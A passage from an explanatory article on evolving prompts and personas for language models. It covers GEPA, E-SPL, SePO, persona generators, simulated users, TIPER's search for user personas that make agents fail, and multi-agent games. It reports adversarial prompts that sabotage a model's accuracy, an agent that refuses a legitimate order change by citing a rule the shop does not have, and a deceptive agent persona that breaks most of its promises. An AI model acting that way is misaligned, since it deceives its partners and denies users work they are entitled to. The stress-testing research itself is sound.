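2. Run the parent on a minibatch of three tasks from the feedback set, and record each run in full, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Score the runs and collect written feedback from the evaluator, such as an error message or a list of the instructions that a reply failed to follow.
4. Give a language model the parent prompt, the runs, the scores and the feedback, and have it write an improved prompt.
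5. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. If it passes, add it to the pool and run it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, the search returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. Some systems use several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. For these systems, the search rewrites one prompt per round, taking each in turn.

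GEPA learns most in step 4, which Agrawal and colleagues call reflection. The instructions for this step are to identify any specialised facts about the task that appear in the runs and feedback, plus any strategy that seems to work generally. If the shop's assistant promised a refund for a parcel that had already arrived, a score of zero would show only that something was wrong. A note that the order record showed a delivery on 3 May could lead to a rule about checking delivery dates.

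One of their tasks shows how such lessons build up. The model had to turn a user's private query into a request that an outside model could answer without learning anything private. The starting prompt contained little more than that instruction and scored 82.3. An early rewrite, which scored 91.0, included instructions to leave out names, dates and links while keeping the purpose of the query. A later one, which scored 94.4, included advice to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of a particular course code, a detail that presumably came from one of the runs.

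The test in step 5 is cheap but unreliable. If the parent and child each pass any given task with probability 0.6, and all runs are independent, the child will still score higher than its parent across three tasks about 34% of the time. A better child, with a pass rate of 0.7, will do so only about 44% of the time. The test saves money by rejecting most children early, but the validation run is needed to identify the real improvements.

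Validation uses most of the budget. With 300 validation tasks, a rejected child takes six rollouts and an accepted one takes 306. One experiment of that size, on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, had a total budget of 6,871 rollouts, enough to accept at most 21 new prompts. GEPA therefore depends on each rewrite being likely to improve the prompt.

### Choosing parents task by task

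A search that always breeds from the best prompt so far tends to get stuck and use its remaining rollouts on small variations of one idea. To avoid this, GEPA also breeds from prompts that do well on only some tasks. It chooses parents from the Pareto frontier, treating each validation task as a separate objective. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

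Suppose there are four candidates and three tasks, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.60 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A, B and C each have the highest score on one task, so all three can become parents. The search picks among them in proportion to the number of tasks they lead, so here each has a one-in-three chance. D leads on no task and can't become a parent, although its average is higher than A's. C scores higher than D on every task, so D has no strength that C lacks. A scores 0.9 on the first task, and one of its children might keep that score and do better on the others.

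GEPA's rule for choosing parents is stricter than membership of the Pareto frontier. A fifth candidate, E, that scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 would have the highest average of the five, 0.67. It would be on the frontier because no other candidate matches it on every task. But it would never become a parent, because it comes second on all three tasks. GEPA would still keep E in the pool and return it as the winner if the search stopped there.

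This is less of a problem when tasks are pass or fail, like the shop's complaints, because every candidate that passes a task ties for the best score on it. A candidate's chance of being picked is then proportional to the number of tasks it passes plus the number that every candidate fails. This is close to roulette selection, except that GEPA first removes any candidate if another passes all the same tasks and at least one more. The cautious auditor would be removed only if another persona passed the same five complaints and at least one other.

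Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's selection rule by changing it and keeping the rest of the method the same. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the starting prompts averaged 48.8. Breeding only from the best candidate raised the average to 54.9, breeding from the best four raised it to 54.0, and choosing parents task by task raised it to 61.3. On a test of following precise instructions, breeding only from the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

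GEPA also has an optional form of crossover, called merge, for systems with several prompts. If one line of descent has improved the query-writing prompt and another has improved the summarising prompt, merge combines the two prompts in one candidate. Merge does not apply to a search over a single persona, which has only one prompt. In systems with several prompts, merge raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2 to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B.

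### GEPA against reinforcement learning

GEPA's best-known comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that runs the model several times on the same question and adjusts the weights to make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. GRPO had 24,000 training rollouts on each task. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B on test questions that the search hadn't used.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
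|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (private queries) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
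| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, but nearly all of its average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. Its average lead on the other four tasks is only 0.65 points, and it lost by six points on AIME 2025.

HotpotQA and HoVer are also tasks where a few sentences of explanation can help a lot. The system searches Wikipedia more than once, and the starting prompt for the second HotpotQA search listed only the model's input and output fields. One evolved prompt included an instruction to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. With GRPO, the model had to learn such things from scores alone. A better starting prompt would probably have narrowed the gap.

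The figure of "up to 35 times fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But GRPO finished below the starting prompt on that task, so its rollouts produced no improvement. The full GEPA run there used 3,593 rollouts, about a seventh of GRPO's total. Over the six tasks, GEPA's full runs used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. These ratios slightly understate GEPA's advantage, since its totals include validation and GRPO's don't.

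GEPA's lead over GRPO was about the same when Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer. This test addresses the possible objection that GRPO had adjusted only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than training all of them.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights aren't public, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.0 to 65.2, and the runs cost $86 in total. The prompts it evolved for Qwen3 8B scored 62.0 on GPT-4.1 Mini without changes. SPRIG's prompts transferred much worse to other models. GEPA's prompts contain facts about the task, which are useful to any model, whereas SPRIG's contain general advice that a better model may not need.

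The same loop can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without contradicting the task or leaving out necessary information. The winning prompt added a few pieces of trivia, such as that honey never spoils, to an ordinary instruction about answer format. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, a drop that a person reading the prompt would be unlikely to predict. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

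### Searches that change more than the prompt

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning can Facilitate Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, combine prompt evolution with reinforcement learning in a method called E-SPL. In each round, the model attempts the same problems under several system prompts. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its own prompt. The method also uses these attempts to identify the best prompt. A copy of the original model reviews the mistakes made under that prompt and edits the prompt to prevent them. Because the prompt search reuses the training attempts, it adds little computation.

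Scores from different rounds aren't comparable, because the problems change and the model keeps improving. A prompt that scores 0.6 late in training may be worse than one that scored 0.4 at the start. E-SPL therefore uses TrueSkill, a rating system that needs only the order in which competitors finished. Each prompt has an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ, and its chance of selection rises with

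μ + λσ,

where λ controls how strongly the search favours prompts it has little evidence about. A mutated child starts with its parent's μ and a larger σ, so it is likely to get a trial soon.

The success rates below are percentages. The mathematics tests used DeepSeek v3.1, and the web-search test used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | Original model | Prompt evolution only | Reinforcement learning only | Both (E-SPL) |
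|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| HMMT November 2025 (competition mathematics) | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME (harder mathematics) | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Questions needing a search tool | 6.6 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

On AIME 2025, adding prompt evolution to reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 56.3% to 60.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to little more than one problem. The combination's wins on all four tests are more convincing. Prompt evolution alone roughly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but scored ten points lower on the search questions. Zhang, Chen and Stadie suggest that prompts are good at storing principles that can be put into words, while weights are better for skills that come with practice. That would explain the pattern, though they didn't test it directly.

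Crossover was as unpredictable here as in GEPA. It sped up early learning, but on BeyondAIME the run with crossover finished at 42.5%, below the 45.1% in the table, which came from a run that used only mutation. On HMMT, crossover helped slightly, with 52.7% against 51.6% without it. Crossover spreads a good idea through the population quickly, but it also makes the candidates more alike, so the search has fewer alternatives to explore later.

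Unlike E-SPL, SePO also improves the model that edits the prompts, by evolving that optimiser's own system prompt. The optimiser is a language model that improves prompts, so it can apply the same procedure to its own instructions. In the first stage, it rewrites its own prompt, and the search scores each version by how much it helps on a mixture of tasks. In the second stage, the best version stays fixed while the optimiser improves the prompt for one task. SePO can reuse the same optimiser prompt for other tasks, whereas Promptbreeder has to relearn how to mutate prompts for each one.

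In both stages SePO keeps an archive of earlier candidates, so the search can go back to an old prompt if the newest one leads nowhere. Higher-scoring prompts are more likely to become parents, but the search multiplies each prompt's weight by

1 / (1 + c)^0.4,

where c is the number of children it already has. A prompt with four children gets about half the weight of an equally good one with none.

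Tao and colleagues tested SePO on five tasks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimiser. Average accuracy was 71.9% with a hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and 76.4% with SePO. SePO averaged 74.9% when the optimiser's prompt was left as a person had written it, and 72.6% when the archive was removed and it always worked from the latest candidate. Changing the optimiser's prompt, the most novel part of SePO, therefore improved accuracy less than being able to return to earlier prompts.

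The evolved prompts keep their original role and answer format, and add procedures for avoiding particular mistakes. For example, the programming prompt guards against reusing the names of Python's built-in "max" and "min" functions. As in the grammar search, the role was there from the start, so its survival is weak evidence that it helped.

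## Searching for a varied set of personas, including simulated users

After two generations, all four of the shop's personas began "You are a warm hotel host". Breeding only from the best candidates quickly makes a population alike. If one persona's descendants double in number every generation, they fill a population of 64 in six generations. Chance also makes a population alike, but more slowly, because a line that dies out doesn't come back.

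This does little harm when the shop wants one persona for its assistant, but it's a serious problem when the shop wants fifty pretend customers to test the assistant on. Quality-diversity search is meant for the second job, because it looks for many good candidates that behave differently instead of one best candidate.

### Archives and islands

MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, keeps variety by limiting which candidates compete with each other. Someone chooses a few measurable features and divides each into ranges to make a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. The search mutates a candidate from the grid, scores the child, measures its features and compares the child only with the candidate already in the matching cell. If that cell is empty, the child takes it, whatever its score.

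Suppose the shop sorts pretend customers by patience and by how readily they give details, and scores each for realism out of ten. These scores are invented:

| | Gives every detail at once | Gives details only when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 9 | 7 |
| Impatient | 8 | 4 |

A new customer who is impatient, gives details only when asked and scores 5 will replace the customer in the same cell who scored 4. The search will discard a new customer who is patient, gives every detail and scores 8, because that cell already holds a customer who scored 9. A search that kept the four highest scores would discard the 5 and keep the 8.

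MAP-Elites preserves only the differences that someone chose to measure. If the grid has no feature for politeness, every customer in it could be polite. Adding features soon makes the grid unmanageable. With five ranges per feature, two features give 25 cells and six give 15,625. GEPA's task-by-task selection also protects unusual candidates, but two prompts can score best on different tasks while behaving similarly.

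*Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) compared MAP-Elites with random search. A grammar generated the prompts, which could include worked examples, one of ten generic roles, and a request to think in a given number of steps. Four models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, answered questions from seven reasoning tasks, and a prompt's fitness was its accuracy on 50 questions. The comparison used a grid of 25 cells, based on the number of examples and reasoning steps. MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the cells with "high performers" in 21 of 28 runs, and random search did so in 6.

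The advantage was statistically significant on only two of the seven tasks. The threshold for a high performer was also low, at accuracy above 55% when six of the tasks had only two possible answers. On 50 two-answer questions, a prompt that left the model guessing would pass that threshold about 24% of the time, and most cells got several attempts. Luck helped both methods, so the comparison is still useful, but many of the "high performers" may not have been very good.

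On a logical deduction task, the grid showed that nearly all the high-performing prompts had no worked examples, however many reasoning steps they called for. A search that kept only the best prompt would have missed this pattern. Including a role made no significant difference to performance overall, though Santos and colleagues point out that their roles were generic and the same for every task. Because the grid's features described the prompt's text, two prompts in different cells could make a model behave identically. A search for varied behaviour should therefore measure what the model does.

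A search can keep variety without a grid by splitting its population into several smaller ones, called islands, that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. A persona that takes over one island can't displace candidates on the others until the next exchange. Frequent exchange turns the islands back into one population, while no exchange leaves some of them using their budget on poor candidates. This method doesn't require deciding in advance which differences count, but two islands can still arrive at the same answer.

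### Evolving a program that writes personas

*Persona Generators*, a paper from Google DeepMind, evolves the program that writes the personas, so the search doesn't have to be repeated for each new situation. A shop that instead evolved fifty varied simulated customers to test refunds would have to start again to test deliveries. The program takes a short description of a situation, a list of the ways people in it might differ (the axes), and the number of personas wanted. It returns that many descriptions of people.

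The aim was to cover the range of possible people, including rare ones, rather than to match how common each kind of person is, as in most earlier work. This matters for testing. If one customer in a hundred behaves in a way that breaks the assistant, a representative sample of 25 has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of including no such customer.

Write φ for the program's code, c for the situation, D for the axes, N for the number of personas and I for the questions used to test them. G is the set of personas the program writes, Ψ turns each persona's answers into numbers, and M measures how varied those numbers are. The search looks for

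φ* = argmax over φ of E[ M( Ψ( G_φ(c, D, N), I ) ) ],

the code that produces the most varied sets on average over many situations. Unlike GEPA's formula, this one gives a single score to the whole set.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires, modelled on four established psychological tests. Each had a situation, usually two or three axes, and questions answered on a five-point scale. One was about reactions in 2035 to AI that automates nearly all office work, with axes for how threatening people find it and how much opportunity they see in it. Others were about the morale of Greek soldiers at Troy and trust during the Salem witch trials. The search used 30 questionnaires for training and 10 for validation, leaving 10 for the final test.

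Every program worked in two stages. In the first, Gemma 3 27B wrote a short outline of each person in turn and decided where they stood on the axes. In the second, it expanded all the outlines separately and in parallel. Mutation could rewrite either stage but couldn't merge the two. For each questionnaire, a program wrote 25 personas, and Gemma then played each one. For every question, it considered what kind of situation this was, what kind of person the character was, and what such a person would do, with no memory of earlier answers. Averaging a persona's answers for each axis gave its position in a two- or three-dimensional space.

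Six measures describe how well the 25 points fill that space:

- Coverage: the share of the space that lies within a set distance of some persona. The distance is one at which an evenly spread set would cover about 99%.
- Convex hull volume: the size of the smallest convex shape that contains every point.
- Average distance between pairs of personas.
- Minimum distance between any two personas, which exposes near-duplicates.
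- Dispersion: the radius of the largest empty region.
- KL divergence: how far the points depart from an even spread.

A set of personas can easily score well on any one of these measures and still be poorly spread out. For example, four personas at the corners of a square give the largest possible convex hull but leave the middle empty, which coverage or dispersion would reveal.

The search ran for 500 iterations on ten islands, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the code. Each island kept its best program for each of the six measures, so the search could hold up to 60 different programs. About every 100 iterations, it replaced the programs on the weakest islands with copies from the strongest.

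### How well the evolved programs did

The researchers compared the best evolved program with four alternatives. The first, Nemotron Personas, is a fixed collection of 100,000 personas based on American population statistics. The second is the standard generator in Concordia, the simulation software they used, which invents childhood memories to explain how someone behaves now. The third gives the model only a name. The fourth is a program that Claude Opus 4.6 produced by rewriting the same starting code once, with the same goal of diversity.

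On the ten test questionnaires, the evolved program covered 82% of the space. The best alternative covered 73%, Claude's rewrite 65% and names alone 44%. The evolved program also did best on the other measures the researchers reported for the test. When they asked for 100 personas at a time, the evolved program still had the largest hull and the highest coverage, but Claude's rewrite produced a more even spread.

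A program could score well by inventing impossible people, so the researchers had 100 personas from each source take a Big Five personality test and compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people.

| Source of personas | Personas within the human range (%) | Human range covered (%) | Divergence from human answers (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98.0 | 62.9 | 0.99 |
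| Claude's single rewrite | 100.0 | 54.1 | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100.0 | 51.5 | 3.00 |
| Concordia's generator | 100.0 | 44.0 | 3.73 |
| Name only | 100.0 | 28.1 | 5.03 |

Surprisingly, a program designed to spread personas out matched real people better than a collection built from population statistics, probably because the other personas were so bunched together. Language models tend to play agreeable, conventional characters even when the description gives a realistic age, job and home town, so pushing the personas apart moved them towards the real distribution. They still covered noticeably less of the human range than a separate group of real people, who covered 91% when scored in the same way.

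The search never saw the human answers, but the Big Five test was one of four sources the training questionnaires were modelled on, so it was not entirely new. The personas themselves are a bigger reason for caution. One of them, a former electrician called Elias, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", which names an axis of the questionnaire he is about to answer. The published examples from two other top programs contain similar numbers. Gemma could have converted such a number into "strongly agree" without using anything else about the character. Some of the measured variety may therefore come from scores written into the personas.

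Tests without a questionnaire are better evidence that the characters differ. The researchers asked personas to react to two imaginary products, a meal-delivery plan and an assistant for people moving to London, and listed every distinct problem that any set of personas raised. The evolved program's personas found 76.9% of the problems with the meal plan, and those from Claude's rewrite found 73.8%, a gap within the margin of error. Personas consisting of only a name found 15.7%. For the London assistant, the evolved program's personas found 78.9% of the problems and those from Claude's rewrite found 73.7%. The evolved program's personas raised practical difficulties such as shared fridges in rented flats and deposits due before the first salary.

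The program also worked with models it hadn't evolved on. Coverage on the test questionnaires was 75% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writing and playing the personas, and 81% with Qwen 3.5 27B, close to the original 82%. Both models produced larger hulls than Gemma but a less even spread.

Four changes from the starting programs appeared again and again on separate islands:

- Personas described themselves in the first person.
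- The program chose each persona's position on the axes by a numerical method that spaces points evenly, and only then asked the model to describe someone who fitted.
- Beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions replaced childhood memories.
- Personas included examples of how they would act in particular situations.

The numerical method probably matters a great deal, though the researchers didn't isolate its effect. A model asked for 25 different people can repeat the same few types. It has less freedom to do so when the program has already set the next person's scores at 0.91 for threat and 0.23 for opportunity.

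Some of these ideas predated the search. The numerical method was in one of the three starting programs. In the mutation instructions, the researchers suggested replacing memories with core beliefs or decision rules, and adding examples of reactions to social situations. The search showed which of these ideas worked, and the evidence for this is decent because several islands converged on the same ones.

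The 25 million calls to Gemma took about three days and used 25 to 50 billion input tokens, at one to two thousand per call. Anyone can now use the finished programs cheaply. But a single rewrite by a strong model did nearly as well on the product tests, so a shop that needs just one set of test customers should try that before paying for a search.

### Personas for more varied ideas

Varied personas can also make a model's ideas more varied. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims for a set of personas. One is to represent a large pool, so that everyone in the pool resembles some member of the set. The other is to make the members as unlike each other as possible. For the second aim, they evolved personas by rewarding distance from existing ones, without considering the ideas the personas produced.

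They then asked a model for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can. Compared with no persona, the evolved set raised their measure of response diversity by 79% and a judge's creativity score from 2.72 to 3.10, while usefulness fell by about 5%. In all six matched comparisons, sets chosen for distance produced more varied responses than sets chosen to represent the pool. But a prompt that asked for creativity, with no personas, raised diversity about twice as high as the evolved personas did, and using both raised it a little further. The creativity prompt reduced usefulness much more than the personas did, so personas may suit someone who wants some variety without strange answers.

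### Simulated users who behave like people

The shop's pretend customers have to hold a conversation, which is harder than filling in a questionnaire. A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation to test an agent. The shop gives it a goal and some private facts, such as an order number, then checks whether the agent did the right thing. By default, simulated users are polite, consistent and quick to give information, so an agent that does well with them may struggle with real customers.

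In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) presented Persona Policies, a method that evolves programs for generating more realistic simulated users. Each persona changes how the user communicates but not the user's goal or the facts. The starting program varied terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, and mutation could change both the traits and the code.

To score a program, they ran its personas in conversations with an agent and reduced each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objected. Half of the score's purpose is human-likeness. A classifier, trained to tell real conversations from ones with the default simulated user, estimates the probability that each conversation is human. The other half is coverage of the human range. Let d₁ be the average distance from a real user to the nearest persona, d₂ the average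 distance from a persona to the nearest real user, and d the average distance between two real users. Then

coverage = 1 − (d₁ + d₂) / 2d,

with any negative result counted as zero. Ten copies of one realistic customer would have a low d₂ but a high d₁, because most real users would be far from all ten. Personas that fooled the classifier with strange behaviour would have a high d₂. The final fitness is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage, and the weight on coverage rises as the number of personas per task goes up from five to ten.

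The search stored its programs in a MAP-Elites grid whose features were these same two scores, so it kept programs with different trade-offs between realism and variety. Variety in the kinds of customer, such as angry or forgetful ones, had to come from the coverage score, because the grid didn't reserve cells for them.

On a set of retail customer-service tasks, fitness rose from 0.08 with the default user to 0.69, against 0.78 for real people. Sixteen people then read retail conversations without knowing who had written them. They judged the evolved users to be human 80.4% of the time, real users 80.0% of the time and the default user 46.5% of the time. The sample was only 87 conversations, but the difference between the evolved and default users is too large to be due to chance. Another run began with only cooperative traits, such as politeness and patience, and ended with similar scores.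 So the awkward behaviour came from the human data and didn't depend on the starting traits.

The classifier misses some differences between evolved users and real people. On general chatbot conversations, the evolved users scored 0.990 for human-likeness and real people scored 0.989, so the score had almost no room left to rise. Yet when Chopra and colleagues compared average behaviour on four aspects of communication, the evolved users were only 50% similar to the human reference, while real users were 81% similar.

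They also trained one agent partly on conversations with the evolved users and another only on conversations with the default user, then had 36 people try them in 239 live chats. The first agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the second 29.5%. If the chats were split evenly, that gap is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in unwanted actions, 10.2% for the first agent and 18.6% for the second, is somewhat stronger evidence.

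### Searching for the users an agent fails with

Testing an agent on a realistic set of customers shows how well it performs in general, but the shop may also want to know which customers it handles worst. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* introduces TIPER, a method that searches for a user persona under which a given agent fails.

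A search that rewarded only agent failure would select personas that cause the simulated user to make errors, because those errors can make the task impossible. Suppose a simulated customer is supposed to exchange a lamp and a rug, but tells the agent that the lamp is the only item. The agent exchanges the lamp, the checker finds the rug unchanged, and the agent gets a zero it didn't deserve. The researchers audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, an earlier benchmark with sceptical, confused, impatient and incoherent users, and found simulator errors serious enough to affect the task in 244 of them (28%). In 156, the user contradicted the task instructions, as in the lamp example. In 27, the user made up or misstated a fact.

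TIPER therefore requires task integrity, which means that the simulated user keeps to the assigned goal, the facts and the limits of the situation, so that the agent could still succeed. Let p₀ be the default user and p a candidate persona. Let Jᵢ(p) be the agent's average score on task i with that persona, counting only conversations in which the user kept to the task. Let ρ(p) be the average share of such conversations. With N tasks, the aim is to maximise

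R(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Jᵢ(p₀) − Jᵢ(p) ], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small allowance for errors. In words, the search wants the persona that lowers the agent's score most while nearly all the conversations remain fair.

The researchers divided each set of tasks into three groups. The search learns from conversations on the search tasks, usually 30, and uses the rank tasks, also usually 30, to choose which personas to keep. The test tasks, between 40 and 57, are used only at the end, so the reported drop is measured on tasks that the search did not tailor its persona to.

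In each of 15 generations, GPT-5.5 rewrites a parent persona to exploit a weakness that the agent showed on about ten search tasks. Preliminary checks reject the new persona if it is unrealistic, mentions details of a particular task or nearly repeats an earlier attempt. If the persona passes these checks and lowers the agent's score on the same search tasks, the researchers run it twice on every rank task and apply the integrity gate.

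At the gate, two language-model judges examine the conversations in which the agent failed. The gate rejects the persona if the user was at fault in more than 5% of them, so with fewer than 20 failures, a single user error is enough for rejection. Personas that pass go through Pareto selection, which keeps up to three that make the agent fail on different tasks. At the end, the persona with the lowest average score on the rank tasks goes to the test. There, the researchers also discard any conversation that either judge considers unfair.

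### What TIPER found

TIPER lowered GPT-5.4's score in all 12 settings. Each score below is the average over three attempts per test task.

| Setting | Default user (%) | Evolved user (%) | Drop (points) | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 81.5 | 56.2 | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking support | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
| Retail support | 78.4 | 71.6 | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
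| Airline support | 86.7 | 76.7 | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 89.9 | 56.2 | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
| Database queries | 65.2 | 50.4 | 14.8 | 4.3 to 25.5 |
| Choosing software actions | 52.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
| Coding | 44.6 | 27.2 | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Food delivery | 66.7 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| In-store services | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 to 20.8 |
| Online travel | 51.7 | 34.2 | 17.5 | 6.7 to 28.3 |
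| Several services at once | 54.2 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 to 32.5 |

The intervals for banking, retail and airline support include negative values, so those three drops could be chance. The other drops are less likely to be chance, and chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every setting. Consistency also fell. GPT-5.4 solved 79% of the mathematics problems on all three attempts with the default user, but only 25% with the evolved one.

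The researchers repeated the search for six other agents in four of the settings. With GPT-5.4 included, the score fell in all 28 combinations of agent and setting, by a median of 22.9 points. The smallest drop was 0.8 points, for GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and the largest was 39.5, for Qwen3.7-Plus on telecom support.

Behaviour that sounds difficult often lowered agents' scores less than calmer behaviour did. The researchers tried four fixed kinds of user, including an emotional one and one who wandered off the subject, with two agents in four settings. TIPER's persona lowered scores more every time, and the wandering customer raised GPT-5.4's retail score by 6.2 points. The evolved personas were often quite calm, and many gave information sparingly, made one request at a time, or let the agent's wrong assumptions stand.

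In one retail task, a customer wanted a new address and a different laptop on one order, and a different watch on another. The default user asked for everything early on, and the agent made all the changes. The evolved user made the conversation more awkward by mentioning the items gradually, but had given every detail and approved a full summary before the agent acted. The agent then refused to change both the address and the laptop, on the mistaken grounds that the shop's rules allowed only one change per order.

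The integrity gate made the search more effective. On telecom support, GPT-5.4's score dropped 25.3 points with the full method and 10.5 without the gate. The researchers suggest that personas that break tasks don't carry over to new tasks. The scoring may also contribute, because the test discards unfair conversations and so gives little credit to personas that win by breaking tasks.

How far the agent's score drops depends heavily on which model plays the user. GPT-5.4 played every user during the search, and with it the telecom persona lowered the score by 25.3 points. The same persona lowered the score by only 4.3 points when DeepSeek's V4 Flash played it and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. In food delivery, the drop shrank from 25.0 points to 12.5 with V4 Flash and 5.8 with Sonnet 5. TIPER therefore finds personas that cause trouble when a particular model plays them, and a human customer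 who fitted the same description might cause much less.

### What the integrity judge can miss

In the comparison with fixed kinds of user, the judges found serious user errors in at most 2.5% of the failed conversations with TIPER's personas. This figure may be too low, because the same two models also ran the gate during the search. If both models miss the same kind of error, the search can favour personas that produce it, and the final check will miss it too. GPT-5.5 also receives the gate's reasons for rejecting a persona, which helps it write one that stays just within the rules.

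Human review provides better evidence. Annotators who had not seen the automatic judges' verdicts reviewed 150 failed conversations that the judges had accepted. They considered 148 of them fair and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. Broken tasks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the drops. However, the sample covered only GPT-5.4 in five settings, which did not include retail support.

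People should have checked the retail persona. Judges for customer-service tasks are instructed to treat a false alarm as far more damaging than a miss, and to allow "passive omission". A customer who wants to exchange a lamp and a rug may fail to mention the rug, but may not say that the lamp is the only item. This allowance is reasonable because people do forget things, but an agent can't exchange a rug it doesn't know about. The evolved retail persona goes further than omission. When the agent asks whether there is anything else, it may reply that "this is the only item I am changing in this part", which is literally true but easily misunderstood. The persona does list everything if the agent asks about the whole order, so a sufficiently careful agent could succeed.

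The coding tasks raise a similar question. In one, the user knew which temperatures and wind speeds counted as "cold" or "breezy". The agent asked about units, cut-off points and phrasing in one message. The user replied that the units weren't specified, asked for a simple phrase and said nothing about the cut-offs. The agent made up its own cut-offs and failed the task. Under the rules, this is the agent's fault, because it would have got the answer by asking again. Someone who thinks users should answer a direct question the first time would blame the user.

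The judge also does not assess how common such customers are. On a measure of similarity to real users, TIPER's personas scored 73 for airline support and 74 for retail, slightly above the default user's 68 and 72 but well below the 91 and 93 of real people. A shop that keeps its chat logs could count how often customers hold back details in this way, and fix the failures its customers are likely to cause.

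## Scoring personas and rules by how groups of agents fare

The searches so far change only one side of a conversation. The shop can evolve an assistant on fixed complaints, or evolve simulated customers against a fixed assistant. If it runs separate agents for billing, delivery and refunds, each agent's persona also affects how well the others do. For example, a billing agent that trusts the refunds agent saves time if that agent is honest about what it has checked, but gives money away if that agent is dishonest.

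Suppose that agents meet in pairs. Write Aᵢⱼ for the average payoff of persona i when it meets persona j, and xⱼ for the share of the population that has persona j. The fitness of persona i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Whenever the search changes the shares, it can change the fitness of every persona, including ones it hasn't edited. A search over interacting personas therefore has to rescore its survivors each generation, whereas the shop could keep their old scores.

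### The same persona in two games

Fitness also depends on the game. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B one of three hidden personas. The neutral persona only wanted a high payoff, the benevolent one avoided exploiting others, and the deceptive one misled others for its own benefit. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The software reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent couldn't be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose.

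When the agents could send messages, the deceptive persona broke 84% of its promises to cooperate, and its partners stopped cooperating with it. Against a neutral partner it scored 1.69 points a round, while the benevolent persona scored 2.34. The researchers then calculated what would happen if higher-scoring personas spread through a population. With messages, the deceptive persona died out, and the benevolent one took over in 70% of resamplings of the data. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable against the other personas in 86% of resamplings, and an all-deceptive one was stable in 26%. Because these add up to 112%, both populations were stable in at least 12% of resamplings, and in those the winner would depend on which persona was more common at the start.

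The deceptive persona did much better in a four-player game. In each round, an agent either harvested apples or did the cleaning that kept the apples growing. Everyone could harvest whether or not they had cleaned, so the others couldn't withhold cooperation from one cheat without hurting themselves. The figures are points per round.

| Group | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages | Group total, with messages | Newcomer, no messages | Each resident, no messages |
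|---|---|---|---|---|---|
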